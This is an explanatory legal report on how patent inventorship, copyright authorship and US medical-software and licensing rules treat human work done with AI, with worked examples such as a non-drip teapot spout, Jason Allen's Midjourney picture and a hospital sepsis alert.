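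For someone working alone, the 2025 guidance is stricter on paper than the 2024 guidance, even though its comparison of AI with laboratory equipment sounds generous to inventors. Under the 2024 guidance, an engineer who supplied an important half of the solution could be the inventor even if the AI supplied the rest. The engineer must now have known "all the limitations of the claimed invention", meaning every feature that defines it. The agency also says that AI systems may "generate ideas" for an inventor, and cites old cases in which inventors used other people's ideas without those people becoming co-inventors. But it doesn't explain how many of the ideas can come from the AI before the person has no conception of their own.

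Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, notes that the 2025 guidance creates no new law. Courts can ignore it, so a patent that an examiner grants under a lenient reading may still fail in court.

### Three ways to invent a spout

Suppose an engineer wants a teapot spout that doesn't drip. She ends up with a spout that has a sharp lip and, just behind it, a groove with a water-repellent coating. She claims exactly those features in her patent application. The table shows three ways she might have arrived at this design.

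| What the engineer did | What the AI did | 2024 guidance | 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified the lip, groove and coating | Drew the spout and simulated pouring | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| Asked for ways to stop drips and picked one of 40 | Proposed all 40 designs | Probably doesn't qualify | Doubtful |
| Asked for a spout that doesn't drip | Returned this one design | Doesn't qualify | Probably doesn't qualify |

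The engineer who specified the features had a particular solution in mind before she opened the program. The simulation only confirmed it, as the NIH's tests did for AZT. She would still be the inventor even if she had expected the design to fail. But she should be careful about adding details to the claim. If the AI found that the groove works best at 1.2 mm deep and she claims that depth, she is claiming a feature she didn't think of.

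Choosing from 40 designs is harder to classify. Once the engineer has read and understood the one she chose, she has a definite idea of the complete spout in her mind and can describe every part of it. But she would have the same idea after reading a colleague's finished design, and that wouldn't make her its inventor.

Two older chemistry cases reached different results. Jorge Goldstein and David Holman, patent lawyers writing in the law review IDEA (2026), describe *MacMillan v. Moffett* (1970), in which a researcher testing compounds was the first to confirm that one was active. He wasn't its inventor, because somebody else had already conceived its structure. In *Bergendahl v. Sasai* (2016), nobody had conceived the active compound beforehand, and the patent office's appeal board decided that the researcher who identified it among several was the inventor. No person had the idea for the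 spout before the engineer chose it, so she could rely on *Bergendahl*. But a court could decide that picking a design that a machine has fully described isn't the same as working out what an unknown compound is.

The engineer who stated only a goal has the weakest claim, because a goal isn't conception. She might argue that she conceived the spout when she read the AI's answer, but if that were enough, the conception requirement would exclude only people who don't understand their own patent applications. The AI can't be the inventor either, and its developer probably never considered teapot design. If the engineer tells the truth, it seems nobody qualifies as the inventor, and competitors may copy the spout as soon as it is on sale.

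Drug researchers already face this problem. Goldstein and Holman describe a 2025 antibiotics project in which AI generated nearly 30 million candidate structures. The researchers made and tested 22, and one, DN1, was potent against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. They had set the problem and the criteria but didn't know DN1's structure until the AI produced it. Under the rule for chemicals, they could not have conceived DN1 before then, so their claim to be its inventors may depend on how much they did to select it afterwards.

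### What 23 people thought

In August 2024, Shchetynin and colleagues put similar cases to IP students, professors, patent attorneys and AI experts in a pilot survey, published in 2026. They wrote three examples, each in two versions, the second with more human involvement. Respondents had to assume that the inventions were new and not obvious, and say on a five-point scale whether the human met the legal criteria to be named the inventor. One passage in the study gives the number of respondents as 22, but the percentages fit 23. The table converts the percentages into numbers of people.

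| What the human did | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Asked ChatGPT for a bicycle that folds as compactly as possible | 4 | 3 | 16 |
| Then asked for a single frame with a folding fork and chainstays | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Chose which features of an air disinfector an AI should vary, and their ranges | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| Then chose a version with one fan, which used less energy | 15 | 5 | 3 |
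| Asked ChatGPT to improve an Apple touchscreen claim without infringing it | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| Then asked for specific changes to the new claim | 10 | 4 | 9 |

Many respondents seem to have looked for the person who supplied the solution. One experienced patent specialist strongly disagreed that the first bicycle had a human inventor but agreed that the second did, because the user had solved the technical problem. Another read the same prompts and still strongly disagreed that the second had a human inventor, because ChatGPT had added features nobody requested.

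In the air disinfector case, two-thirds of respondents accepted the researcher as the inventor. One specialist explained that the researcher had thought of the possible improvements and used the AI only to test them. That is true of the honeycomb filter, which was on his list. But the claim also specified a gap of 4 mm, and he had only told the AI to try gaps from 0 to 100 mm. On a literal reading of the 2025 guidance, he didn't know that feature until the simulation found it.

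The survey is weak evidence of what the law is. Only 11 respondents had patent experience, the question didn't specify a country, and the answers predate the 2025 guidance. The survey also doesn't show that people trust simulation more than chatbots, because the examples differed in other ways too.

Shchetynin and colleagues want to file real patent applications for inventions with human contributions ranging from 0% to 100%, to find the point at which patent offices start accepting them. The rulings would be useful but might not reveal a threshold, because under the American test one sentence containing the solution can count for more toward inventorship than a year of running experiments.

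### The oath and what happens if it is wrong

Each US inventor must normally sign an oath or declaration that they believe they are an original inventor of what the application claims. Lying in it is punishable by a fine or up to five years in prison. But the USPTO generally presumes that the people named on the application are the real inventors, and most countries don't require applicants to explain how they made the invention. The European Patent Office checks that the named inventor is human but not whether the designation is true.

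Even an applicant who discloses using AI may not find out whether the examiner accepts them as the inventor. Perritt, who defends the flash of insight, asked ChatGPT in November 2024 to design an AI system for finding products that infringe a patent. He applied for a patent on the system and attached a declaration describing how he had used AI. According to Shchetynin and colleagues, the examiner issued a final rejection in March 2025 for obviousness and unpatentable subject matter, but raised no objection about who had invented the system.

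An error is more likely to emerge years later, when the owner sues a competitor and has to hand over documents. This happened in the Federal Circuit's *Fortress Iron, LP v. Digger Specialties, Inc* (2026), a case unrelated to AI. Fortress, a maker of fences and railings, had patented a pre-assembled cable railing and named its owner and an employee as the inventors. Its lawsuit against Digger brought to light that two workers at a Chinese partner company had solved a problem with the cables. Fortress found one of them and added him to the patents. The other, Huang, had left his job in 2016 without leaving contact details.

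A court can correct a patent's list of inventors, but only after giving everyone concerned notice and a hearing. Huang could not be found, so Judge Lourie held in April 2026 that the patents could not be corrected and were therefore invalid. Fortress Iron (2026) filed a petition the following month, but Goldstein and Holman still relied on the ruling that summer.

Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) applies the ruling to AI. If a lawsuit reveals that an AI conceived the whole invention, no human can replace the named inventor, and the patent apparently can't be saved. The law firm advises companies accused of infringement to look for evidence of this. The best source may be the inventor's chat history, which shows who first mentioned each feature and when. No American ruling on a patent for an AI-conceived invention seems to have been widely reported by early December 2026, but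 defendants now have a good reason to seek one.

Goldstein and Holman argue that a patent could be invalid even if the AI supplied only part of the conception, because the AI would be a missing inventor whom nobody can add. This goes too far, since the law defines joint inventors as individuals, and an AI system isn't one. But the patent might still be invalid, because the person named had only part of the idea and no other human had the rest. Volpe Koenig's *If AI Can Be Rightfully Named as a Joint Inventor* calls treating AI as a tool the only coherent path. That removes the need to name the AI as an inventor, but it doesn't change the fact that no human conceived the part the AI supplied.

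### Does the rule encourage people to overstate their part?

An engineer who admits she only stated a goal will probably get no patent. If she falsely says she had the groove in mind all along, she may get one that lasts twenty years. A court might cancel it later, but apart from legal costs and the risk of prosecution, she would be no worse off than if she had told the truth. The threat of invalidity is therefore a poor deterrent. Goldstein and Holman warn that patents may come to be based on "intentionally—or, at best, wishfully—misleading information" about what the AI did.

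Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) advises inventors to write down their thinking before they use AI, and to record why they chose or changed a particular output. These records give an honest inventor useful evidence, but a less honest one can write a few vague sketches before asking the chatbot and later point to whichever most resembles its answer.

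Some of the distortion will be unintentional. Mukherjee and Chang argue that when a person and an AI system keep responding to each other's suggestions, nobody can reliably say which of them produced the idea. A chat history shows who typed a feature first, but not whether an earlier answer from the AI led to it. After a month of such exchanges, the engineer may sincerely believe the groove was her idea.

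The main defence of the present rule is that it makes a named person answerable. That person has signed a declaration, and lawyers can question them about it. But an inventor answers only for the statement about where the idea came from, which is much less than a doctor or a solicitor answers for. If a patented teapot scalds a customer, the customer will sue the manufacturer or the shop, regardless of who invented the spout.

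That statement still protects people whose ideas a company might otherwise patent as its own. Goldstein and Holman propose that Congress abolish the oath, replace "individual" with "inventive entity" in the definition of an inventor, and let the owner of an invention apply without naming anyone. Nobody would then need to exaggerate, but workers like Huang would find it harder to get credit or a share of the patent.

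Mukherjee and Chang propose a better solution. They would name as inventor the person who directed the work and put the invention into practice, even if the AI supplied the crucial insight. The engineer could truthfully sign such a declaration in all three versions of the spout. She could also be required to swear that no other person had supplied the idea, which would still protect human collaborators.

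This would largely abandon the origin test. One survey respondent feared that patent trolls, who collect patents to sue over them, would use AI to generate "tons of junk patents". The obviousness requirement would have to block those patents, and it might do so fairly well if the skilled person is also assumed to have a chatbot.

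## Copyright: creative choice and mechanical production

Unlike patent law, copyright has no obviousness requirement. It lets the creator of a text, picture or piece of music stop others from copying it, usually until seventy years after the creator's death. The quality of the work hardly matters, and a holiday snapshot qualifies as easily as a masterpiece, so much more depends on whether a person created the work. US courts first had to separate a person's contribution from a machine's when photographers claimed copyright in their photographs.

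### The portrait of Oscar Wilde

In 1882 Napoleon Sarony photographed the writer Oscar Wilde in New York, and the Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company sold copies without permission. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court rejected the company's argument that a photograph has no author because it merely reproduces whatever is in front of the camera. The Court defined an author as the person "to whom anything owes its origin". Sarony met this definition because he had made the choices that the camera recorded. He had posed Wilde, arranged the costume and draperies, set the light and shade, and drawn out the expression he wanted.

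The Court conceded that ordinary photography might be "merely mechanical", as the company claimed, and left open whether such pictures have authors. Later courts have usually required only that the photographer chose the framing, angle or moment.

### What "mechanical" means in a phone book

The modern rule comes from *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a dispute over telephone directories. Rural Telephone Service, a Kansas phone company, had listed its subscribers alphabetically with their towns and numbers, and a rival publisher copied the listings. The Supreme Court held that copyright requires originality, however much effort a work took. The author must have created the work independently and with at least a minimal degree of creativity. A compilation of facts can qualify if the facts are chosen or arranged in an original way, but not if the result is "so mechanical or routine as to require no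 creativity whatsoever". Rural's listings did not qualify because they simply put everyone in the area in alphabetical order.

The Court was asking whether the compiler had made any creative choices, not whether a computer could easily sort names. A task can be extremely hard for a machine and still involve no creative choices. In *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008), a company had measured Toyota's cars by hand and spent 80 to 100 hours on each one to build an accurate digital model. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado and several neighbouring states, found no copyright in the models because their makers had tried to copy the cars exactly.

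Conversely, a painter holds the copyright in a seascape even if an image generator could produce a similar one in seconds. No court seems to have read *Feist* to make copyright depend on what a machine could do. If one did, human artists would lose protection as image generators improved, much as lawyers would lose work under the *Lola* remark.

### Thaler's autonomous picture

Stephen Thaler, who tried to patent DABUS's inventions, also tested whether a machine can be an author. In 2019 he applied to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", naming his Creativity Machine as the author and himself as the owner. He wrote on the form that the machine had created the picture autonomously. The Copyright Office refused, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025).

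Judge Millett relied on parts of the Copyright Act that make sense only for people. Copyright lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, certain rights pass to the author's widow, widower or children, and a transfer needs the owner's signature. Millett did not make any one of these a condition of authorship, since married women in the nineteenth century could be authors even when the law stopped them from owning the copyright. But she concluded from the provisions together that Congress meant a human being, and the Act mentions machines only as tools.

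Thaler also argued that he was like an employer, whom the Act treats as the author of what employees create at work. The trial judge had answered that the picture never had a copyright for an employer to acquire.

The ruling applies a status test, and there is now little doubt on that point. The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling on 2 March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). That refusal doesn't endorse the decision, but no appeals court has accepted a nonhuman author, and other courts have rejected claims involving a monkey's photographs and a garden of wildflowers.

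Millett did not decide what happens when a person uses AI and claims to be the author. Thaler argued that he was the author because he had made and directed the machine, but he raised this only after suing. He had repeatedly told the Copyright Office that no human had contributed, so the court refused to consider the argument. The court also did not decide whether the Constitution would allow Congress to protect works without human authors.

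### Why the Copyright Office discounts prompts

Two months before the appeals court ruled, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) addressed whether people who use AI can hold copyright in the resulting work. The Office had received over 10,000 public comments on AI, about half of them on this subject. It concluded that existing law is adequate, that authors can use AI as an aid without losing copyright, and that prompts alone don't give users enough control to qualify for authorship with the technology then generally available.

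The argument relies on an old distinction between ideas, which anyone may use, and their expression, which copyright protects. A customer who asks a painter for a stormy harbour at dusk has supplied an idea. The painter decides where the boats go and how the light falls on the water, so the painter is the author. In the Office's view, someone who prompts an image generator is like the customer, supplying an idea but not its expression.

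The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives examples from Midjourney, an image generator. A user asked for a happy white bunny with low ears in front of a rainbow. Midjourney returned four different pictures. Several of the rabbits had high ears, one was missing an ear, and at least one looked unhappy. According to Midjourney's instructions, a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake, and the system would randomise whatever the user left out.

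In the Copyright Office's view, repeated prompting does not strengthen a user's claim to copyright, because it gives the user more pictures to choose from but no more control over any of them. Sookman (2025), in *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI*, quotes the Office's comparison of repeated prompting to "re-rolling" the dice.

Some older cases support the comparison with a customer. A woman who told programmers what her company's software should do wasn't its author, nor was a builder who gave a draughtsman a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan. But in *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), a man who had a printing firm combine several maps could be the author of the combined map, because he had directed the work in detail and left the printer only "rote or mechanical transcription".

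In *Andrien*, the mechanical nature of the printer's work helped the person claiming copyright. Because the printer had little to decide, the map more clearly belonged to the man giving instructions. Midjourney's users have trouble claiming copyright because it doesn't follow their instructions mechanically enough. The user would have had a much better claim if it had placed every detail exactly where the user wanted.

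The line between assistive tools and image generators is harder to defend than the Copyright Office suggests. The Office treats some AI tools as "assistive", such as those that make an actor look older or fill the space left by an unwanted object. Mondaq's *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance on the Copyrightability of AI-Generated Works* objects that the Office never explains why these tools give the user more control than image generators do. An editor who removes a lamp-post doesn't choose the bricks that appear behind it. Perhaps the best answer is that the bricks are a small part of a picture the editor otherwise made, but that answer depends on how much the tool contributed, not on what kind of tool it is.

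### What drawing, editing and arranging can earn

An AI user can get copyright in their own contribution if it is visible in the result. IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) describes a hand-drawn illustration that its creator gave to an AI system, which turned it into a realistic picture with a three-dimensional nose, lips and rosebuds. The Copyright Office registered the picture but limited the registration to the human drawing still perceptible in it. The shading and realistic features are free for anyone to copy.

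Copyright can also protect the arrangement of machine-generated material. Kristina Kashtanova wrote a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, and used Midjourney for the images. The Copyright Office accepted the text and Kashtanova's selection and arrangement of the images with it, but not the images themselves. According to The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works*, the registration for a novel that Elisa Shupe produced with ChatGPT likewise covers Shupe's selection, coordination and arrangement of the generated text, but not the text itself.

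Such a copyright can be thin. A publisher who reprinted the whole comic would infringe it, but one who used a single picture of Zarya on a poster probably wouldn't.

The Office extended this reasoning to a single image in January 2025, when it registered "A Single Piece of American Cheese". Kent Keirsey, the head of the AI company Invoke, generated a picture of a woman's face, then marked out parts of it for the software to replace about 35 times. One addition was a slice of melted cheese on her head. The Office refused the application at first, but accepted it after Keirsey submitted a time-lapse recording of the process. The registration covers how he selected, coordinated and arranged the generated pieces, much as an artist can hold the copyright in a collage of other people's photographs.

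### Allen's 624 prompts

Jason Allen made "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" with Midjourney in 2022, and it won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. He says he entered prompts at least 624 times, describing the subject, composition, colours and style. He then picked one of the results, touched it up in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software.

Allen applied to register the picture without mentioning AI, but the examiner learned from press coverage that he had used Midjourney. Allen refused to reveal his prompts, saying this would be like explaining a magic trick. The Office offered to consider registering his Photoshop changes if he gave up his claim to the underlying Midjourney image. He declined, and the Office refused the whole application.

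The difference between Allen's picture and Keirsey's is that, in the Office's account, Allen could only accept a whole image or reject it and try again, whereas Keirsey could keep the face and change one part of it. Keirsey may have spent less time on his picture, but under *Feist* effort doesn't count toward originality.

Allen's lawsuit is before Judge William Martinez in the federal trial court in Colorado. In August 2025 Allen asked for judgment without a trial, arguing that he had "a very high degree of direct creative involvement" in the image (quoted in Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler*). The government filed its own request for judgment in January 2026. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* describes the case as fully briefed and predicts that it will produce the first ruling to directly address how much human direction is enough for copyright. No decision seems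 to have been reported by early December 2026.

The ruling may be too narrow to give a general answer. Allen argues that at least some of the picture reflects his creative decisions, but the Office turned him down for claiming all of it. Martinez could agree that some of the picture is Allen's and still uphold the refusal because Allen wouldn't disclaim the rest. The government argues that even if Allen wins, the court can only tell the Office to reconsider the application.

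### Luck in photography and painting

Allen's best argument is that the Office applies a double standard to luck, because photographers own their pictures even when the camera catches something they didn't expect. A street photographer doesn't arrange the passers-by as Sarony arranged Wilde. Painters use accidents too, and Jackson Pollock could not decide exactly where each drop of paint would land.

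Allen also relies on *Bell v. Catalda* (1951), a case about engravings of old paintings. The court remarked that an engraver might change the picture by accident, because of bad eyesight or a clap of thunder, and could then "adopt" the change and copyright it. Allen says he adopted Midjourney's image in the same way.

The Office replies that some randomness doesn't prevent authorship. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* reports the Office's view that authorship depends on how much control a person had, not on whether they could predict the result. Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers and the placement of each addition, and he moved his own body to apply the paint. The engraver startled by thunder still made the mark. But Allen wants to adopt something he didn't make, and he concedes that picking a shell off a beach may not make someone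 its owner.

The reply to *Bell* is convincing. Midjourney produced four images for each prompt, so 624 prompts gave Allen at least 2,496 to choose from. A wedding photographer who takes 2,496 pictures owns the copyright in all of them before choosing any for the album, so a photographer's copyright doesn't depend on selection. Choosing one picture from 2,496 is equivalent to making just over eleven yes-or-no decisions, since 2 to the power of 11 is 2,048, and that would determine very little of a detailed scene. Allen's prompts must have influenced the scene too, but nobody can tell how much without seeing them.

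Still, Allen is partly right about the double standard. A modern phone sets the focus and exposure and often blends several frames, while its owner points and taps. Someone who writes a page about the position and clothing of every figure in a scene has surely made more creative choices than the phone's owner. Sarony may also have worked more like Allen than the Supreme Court knew, since a law review article that Allen cites claims that Sarony relied on assistants to stage the scene and operate the camera.

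A fairer approach would treat prompts as courts treat photographs that someone has copied. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures* (2013), Sony had recreated a photograph of a girl riding on her father's shoulders for a film. The court held that the photographer's copyright didn't cover the pose, the clothing or the church in the background, because he hadn't created them. On the same principle, a prompter might own a distinctive combination of details that they specified and that appeared in the image. Allen might then get some protection, though less than he wants, and he would have to disclose his prompts.

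The Office's objection may also weaken as the technology changes. Its brief sets aside models released since early 2025, which let users edit an image by describing the change in plain English. HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025) notes that the Office has left open the possibility that prompts could count if they sufficiently control the expression. A user who tells such a model to move the lamp to the left and change nothing else works much as Keirsey did.

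AI progress can therefore increase the amount of work that counts as human under this origin test, whereas under a capability test it can only reduce that amount. But a more capable model also produces good pictures from vague requests, so many users may specify less than Allen did and have no copyright claim.

### The same prompts in Europe, China and Britain

EU law protects a work that is the author's "own intellectual creation" and reflects "free and creative choices" (Elmahjub 2025, *The algorithmic muse and the public domain*). In *Painer* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice applied this standard to a portrait of a child. The photographer could make such choices before, during and after taking the picture, for example about the lighting, the angle and the developing.

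It isn't clear whether choosing prompts would be enough for copyright. The standard seems to require a human mind, but it doesn't define how closely that mind must control the result. In 2023 a court in Prague refused to protect a picture of hands signing a contract, generated by DALL-E, partly because the claimant offered little proof of what he contributed.

The Beijing Internet Court was more willing to recognise an AI user as an author the same year. A man named Li had made a picture of a young woman with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and a blogger took it to illustrate a poem. The court held that Li was the author because he had chosen and ordered the prompts, adjusted the settings and refined the picture to his own taste. It noted that people still own their photographs even though cameras have become much more automatic. The blogger had to apologise and pay Li 500 yuan, about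 $70.

The ruling doesn't bind other Chinese courts, and some have been stricter. A court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect pictures of a butterfly-shaped chair after their creator failed to show how she had arrived at them.

Since 1988, when a computer generates a work that has no human author, British law has treated the person who made the necessary arrangements for its creation as the author. The copyright lasts fifty years from the end of the year in which the work was made. The rule doesn't specify whether that person is the user or the company that built the system. In *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games* (2006), an English judge treated the programmer of a pool video game as the author rather than the player, because the player's skill was in playing, not in making pictures. An image generator's user has a better claim than the player because the user asked for a picture.

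The British rule is also hard to reconcile with the requirement that works be original, because courts normally look for originality in the author's creative choices and the rule applies only to works with no human author. In December 2024, the government began a consultation that raised the possibility of abolishing the rule. Elmahjub describes the law as unchanged pending further review, and no repeal seems to have taken effect by early December 2026.

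The table applies each approach to someone who enters 600 prompts, chooses one image and doesn't edit it.

| Approach | What matters | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| US Copyright Office | Human control over the expression | No copyright in the image |
| EU | Free and creative choices reflected in the work | Uncertain |
| Beijing Internet Court | The user's aesthetic choices in prompts and settings | Copyright, if the user can prove the process |
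| UK | Who arranged for the work's creation | Probably copyright, if the special rule works as written |

The number of prompts makes little difference under the American or British approach. The US Copyright Office treats 600 prompts no differently from one, and in Britain a single prompt might be enough. In Beijing and the EU, a long series of deliberate changes would be useful evidence of creative choice, though a user who just pressed the button 600 times would have made very few choices. Allen's secrecy about his prompts would have hurt his case in both places.

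### Should anyone own the picture?

Elmahjub defends a stricter view than the British or Beijing one. On this view, copyright is an exception to the public's freedom to copy, so those who want it for raw AI output must show that the public would benefit. Elmahjub argues that they can't, because the AI's use of probability breaks the link between what a person intends and what appears in the picture. He contrasts this with painting, where the artist controls the brush throughout.

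The public benefit argument is stronger than the probability argument. Someone who can make a picture in a minute hardly needs decades of exclusive rights as an incentive, and if everyone claimed copyright in everything they generated, artists would find it much harder to know what they could safely use. But someone who spends weeks directing a film scene with AI, which a rival can copy immediately, needs protection about as much as a photographer does. The American rules offer that protection through editing and arrangement, and most large projects involve plenty of both.

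Mukherjee and Chang would give the copyright to the human who directed the work, without trying to separate that person's contribution from the machine's. They regard image prompting as a fairly easy case, in which the user writes the prompts and chooses a result while the software generates the image. A report by an AI research agent is harder, because the agent also selects which sources to use and how to organise the material, and the user may then rewrite parts of it. Their proposal would make such cases much easier for courts. But if it applied to every image, it would also protect someone who typed one line and accepted the first result, so some minimum contribution seems necessary.

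### Telling the Office about AI

US applicants must disclose AI-generated material if it makes up more than a trivial part of the work, and exclude it from their claim. A brief statement is enough, and the Copyright Office doesn't ask for a list of tools or percentages. It imposes the same duty on someone who adds illustrations to a novel that is no longer in copyright. By January 2026 it had registered thousands of works made with AI.

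Copyright applicants face a more direct question about how they made their work than patent applicants, who generally don't have to explain how they made an invention. But the Copyright Office handles about half a million applications a year and relies heavily on what applicants tell it. It learned about Allen's use of Midjourney from the news, and about Kashtanova's only after registering the comic. It then cancelled that registration and issued a narrower one. A less famous applicant who doesn't mention using AI may well get a registration for the whole work.

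That registration would be vulnerable later. Copyright exists from the moment someone creates a work, but American authors generally have to register before they can sue for infringement. Once they sue, the defendant can investigate how they made the work. In *Oliver v. Meow Wolf* (2023), a federal court in New Mexico invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude someone else's material. A hidden prompt history could also invalidate a registration, but only if the owner thinks the copyright is worth suing over.

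### Who pays when a picture infringes

A picture with no copyright owner can still infringe someone else's copyright. Ownership depends on who supplied the creative expression, but anyone who copies or distributes protected material can be liable for infringement. If Midjourney had reproduced another artist's painting in Allen's picture, the Office's refusal to register it wouldn't have protected him from a claim over the copies he sold.

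The artist could sue the user, the company that built the system, or both. A freelance artist sued the publisher Hachette, saying it had used AI to make book covers from his work. Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* reports that a judge dismissed the claims because he hadn't shown that the covers were substantially similar to his art. He would have had to show the same similarity if a human designer had made the covers.

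Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. have instead sued Midjourney. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that the case was still at the evidence stage on 29 September 2026, when a judge approved arrangements for Midjourney to hand over its training images and videos. In England, according to Mills's *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (2026), the High Court held Stability AI responsible for trade marks that appeared in its model's output, and the company could not pass that liability to its users.

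Liability for other kinds of harm doesn't depend on copyright. A newspaper that prints a false and damaging story about someone can be liable for defamation whether a reporter or a chatbot wrote it, and even if the story has no copyright.

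## Clinical judgment: when software may advise and when a clinician must decide

In the United States, the FDA and the states share responsibility for regulating medical work that software might do. The FDA regulates medical devices, which can include software, and the states license the people who practise medicine. It matters a great deal whether a clinician makes the final decision, because a program that suggests a treatment to a doctor resembles a device, while one that chooses the treatment by itself resembles a doctor.

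### Four criteria for exempt software

In December 2016 Congress excluded some decision software from the definition of a medical device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The exemption is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Software must meet all four of its criteria:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory testing equipment, or patterns and signals from devices such as heart monitors.
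2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or makes recommendations to one, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional isn't meant to "rely primarily" on them when deciding about a patient.

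The fourth criterion is a weak test of review because it requires only that the doctor be able to check the basis for a recommendation. The software remains exempt even if the doctor never does. Software that advises patients directly fails the third criterion, and the training provider CITI Program calls such software "generally device territory".

A company can sell exempt software without FDA review, and the doctor who uses it remains responsible for the decision. Software that fails a criterion for exemption may need the FDA's permission before it is sold.

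### A sepsis alert and an antibiotic list

Suppose a hospital program monitors every patient on a ward for sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. It sends a nurse the message "82% risk of sepsis, act now". A second program is used for a less urgent task. After a doctor diagnoses a bladder infection, it lists three suitable antibiotics with doses, and shows the guideline it used and the patient's allergies and kidney function.

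| Criterion | Sepsis alert | Antibiotic list |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Fails if it reads a continuous feed from bedside monitors | Passes |
| 2. Medical information | Passes if it uses ordinary chart entries | Passes |
| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Doubtful, because it gives one urgent instruction | Passes |
| 4. Independent review | Probably fails, because it gives no reasons and leaves little time | Passes |

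The alert is almost certainly a device. Its maker could improve its chances of avoiding that classification by using only occasional chart entries and listing the readings behind the score, but a nurse would still have only a few minutes to act. The FDA worries about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, and a nurse under that time pressure is especially likely to do so.

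### What the FDA changed in 2026

The statute has stayed the same, but the FDA has changed how it applies the law. In its September 2022 guidance, the agency interpreted the third criterion strictly. Under that interpretation, software had to offer options, so a program that gave a single answer, or a risk score for a particular disease, fell outside the exemption. The FDA listed sepsis alarms as devices.

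The FDA replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026. The agency now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other criteria. If allergies rule out two of the three antibiotics, the second program can name the third. The program is still legally a device when it does this, so a future FDA could decide to enforce the rules without a new law.

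Commentators disagree about how much this matters. The insurer Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* describes a rewrite that "significantly relaxes" the rules, while the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental shift. Covington's description fits the sepsis alert better, since time-critical use can still bring software under FDA oversight, according to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. The FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a way to promote AI innovation, but Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) points out that the guidance never specifically mentions AI and that the FDA issued it without asking for public comment.

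### Reviewing a program that is better than the reviewer

A doctor can check whether a list of antibiotics follows a guideline, but reviewing a score that a neural network has calculated from 200 variables is much harder. The FDA recommends in its guidance that makers describe in plain language how their software works, what data they developed it on, and how well it performed in testing. This information helps a hospital decide whether to buy the program. A doctor who learns that the program was right for 90% of patients in a trial has a reason to rely on it, but can't tell from that figure whether this patient is among the other 10%.

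Suppose a doctor and a program each judge whether 100 patients need treatment for sepsis. The program judges 90 correctly and the doctor 80. They disagree on 20 patients, of whom the program judges 15 correctly and the doctor five. If the doctor's view always prevails, 80 patients get the right decision, ten fewer than if the program's view always prevailed. The doctor improves on the program only if more than half of the overrides are correct. For example, if the program displays its reasons and they lead the doctor to overrule it six times, four of them correctly, the total rises to 92.

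A doctor's review of a program's advice is worth having when the program's reasons help the doctor spot its mistakes. Without such reasons, review may make the results worse, or the doctor may approve everything.

The exemption becomes harder for makers to claim honestly as software improves. If a program is clearly better than its users, they ought to rely on it, and a maker who encourages them to do so loses the exemption. Better machines therefore tend to bring software into device regulation under section 520, whereas under the *Lola* remark they would remove work from professional regulation. A very accurate program can still remain exempt if it shows the doctor its guideline and the matching facts.

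### Decisions that California and Illinois reserve for people

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act of 2024, governs how health insurers decide whether treatment is medically necessary. Since January 2025, insurers' software has had to use the patient's own history and circumstances, not only group data. The software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do that. They must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history.

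SB 1120 requires the decision-maker to be a licensed doctor (a status test) and to consider the case (a review test), although it sets no minimum time for the review. The review test is essential. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. All of those rejections would have satisfied a rule that required only a licensed doctor's signature.

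The ban doesn't mention approvals, so insurers can apparently still automate those. That makes sense for insurance, where a mistaken approval mostly costs the insurer money and a mistaken denial can leave a patient untreated.

Illinois passed a broader law in August 2025, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. It bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and record-keeping, and to draft treatment plans that they then review and approve. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions, conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions. Each violation can be fined up to $10,000.

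A chatbot could not legally act as a therapist in Illinois even if it helped patients more than the average therapist does. But the Act exempts self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy. A company whose chatbot talks to lonely people at night will presumably call it self-help, and the state may struggle to prove otherwise.

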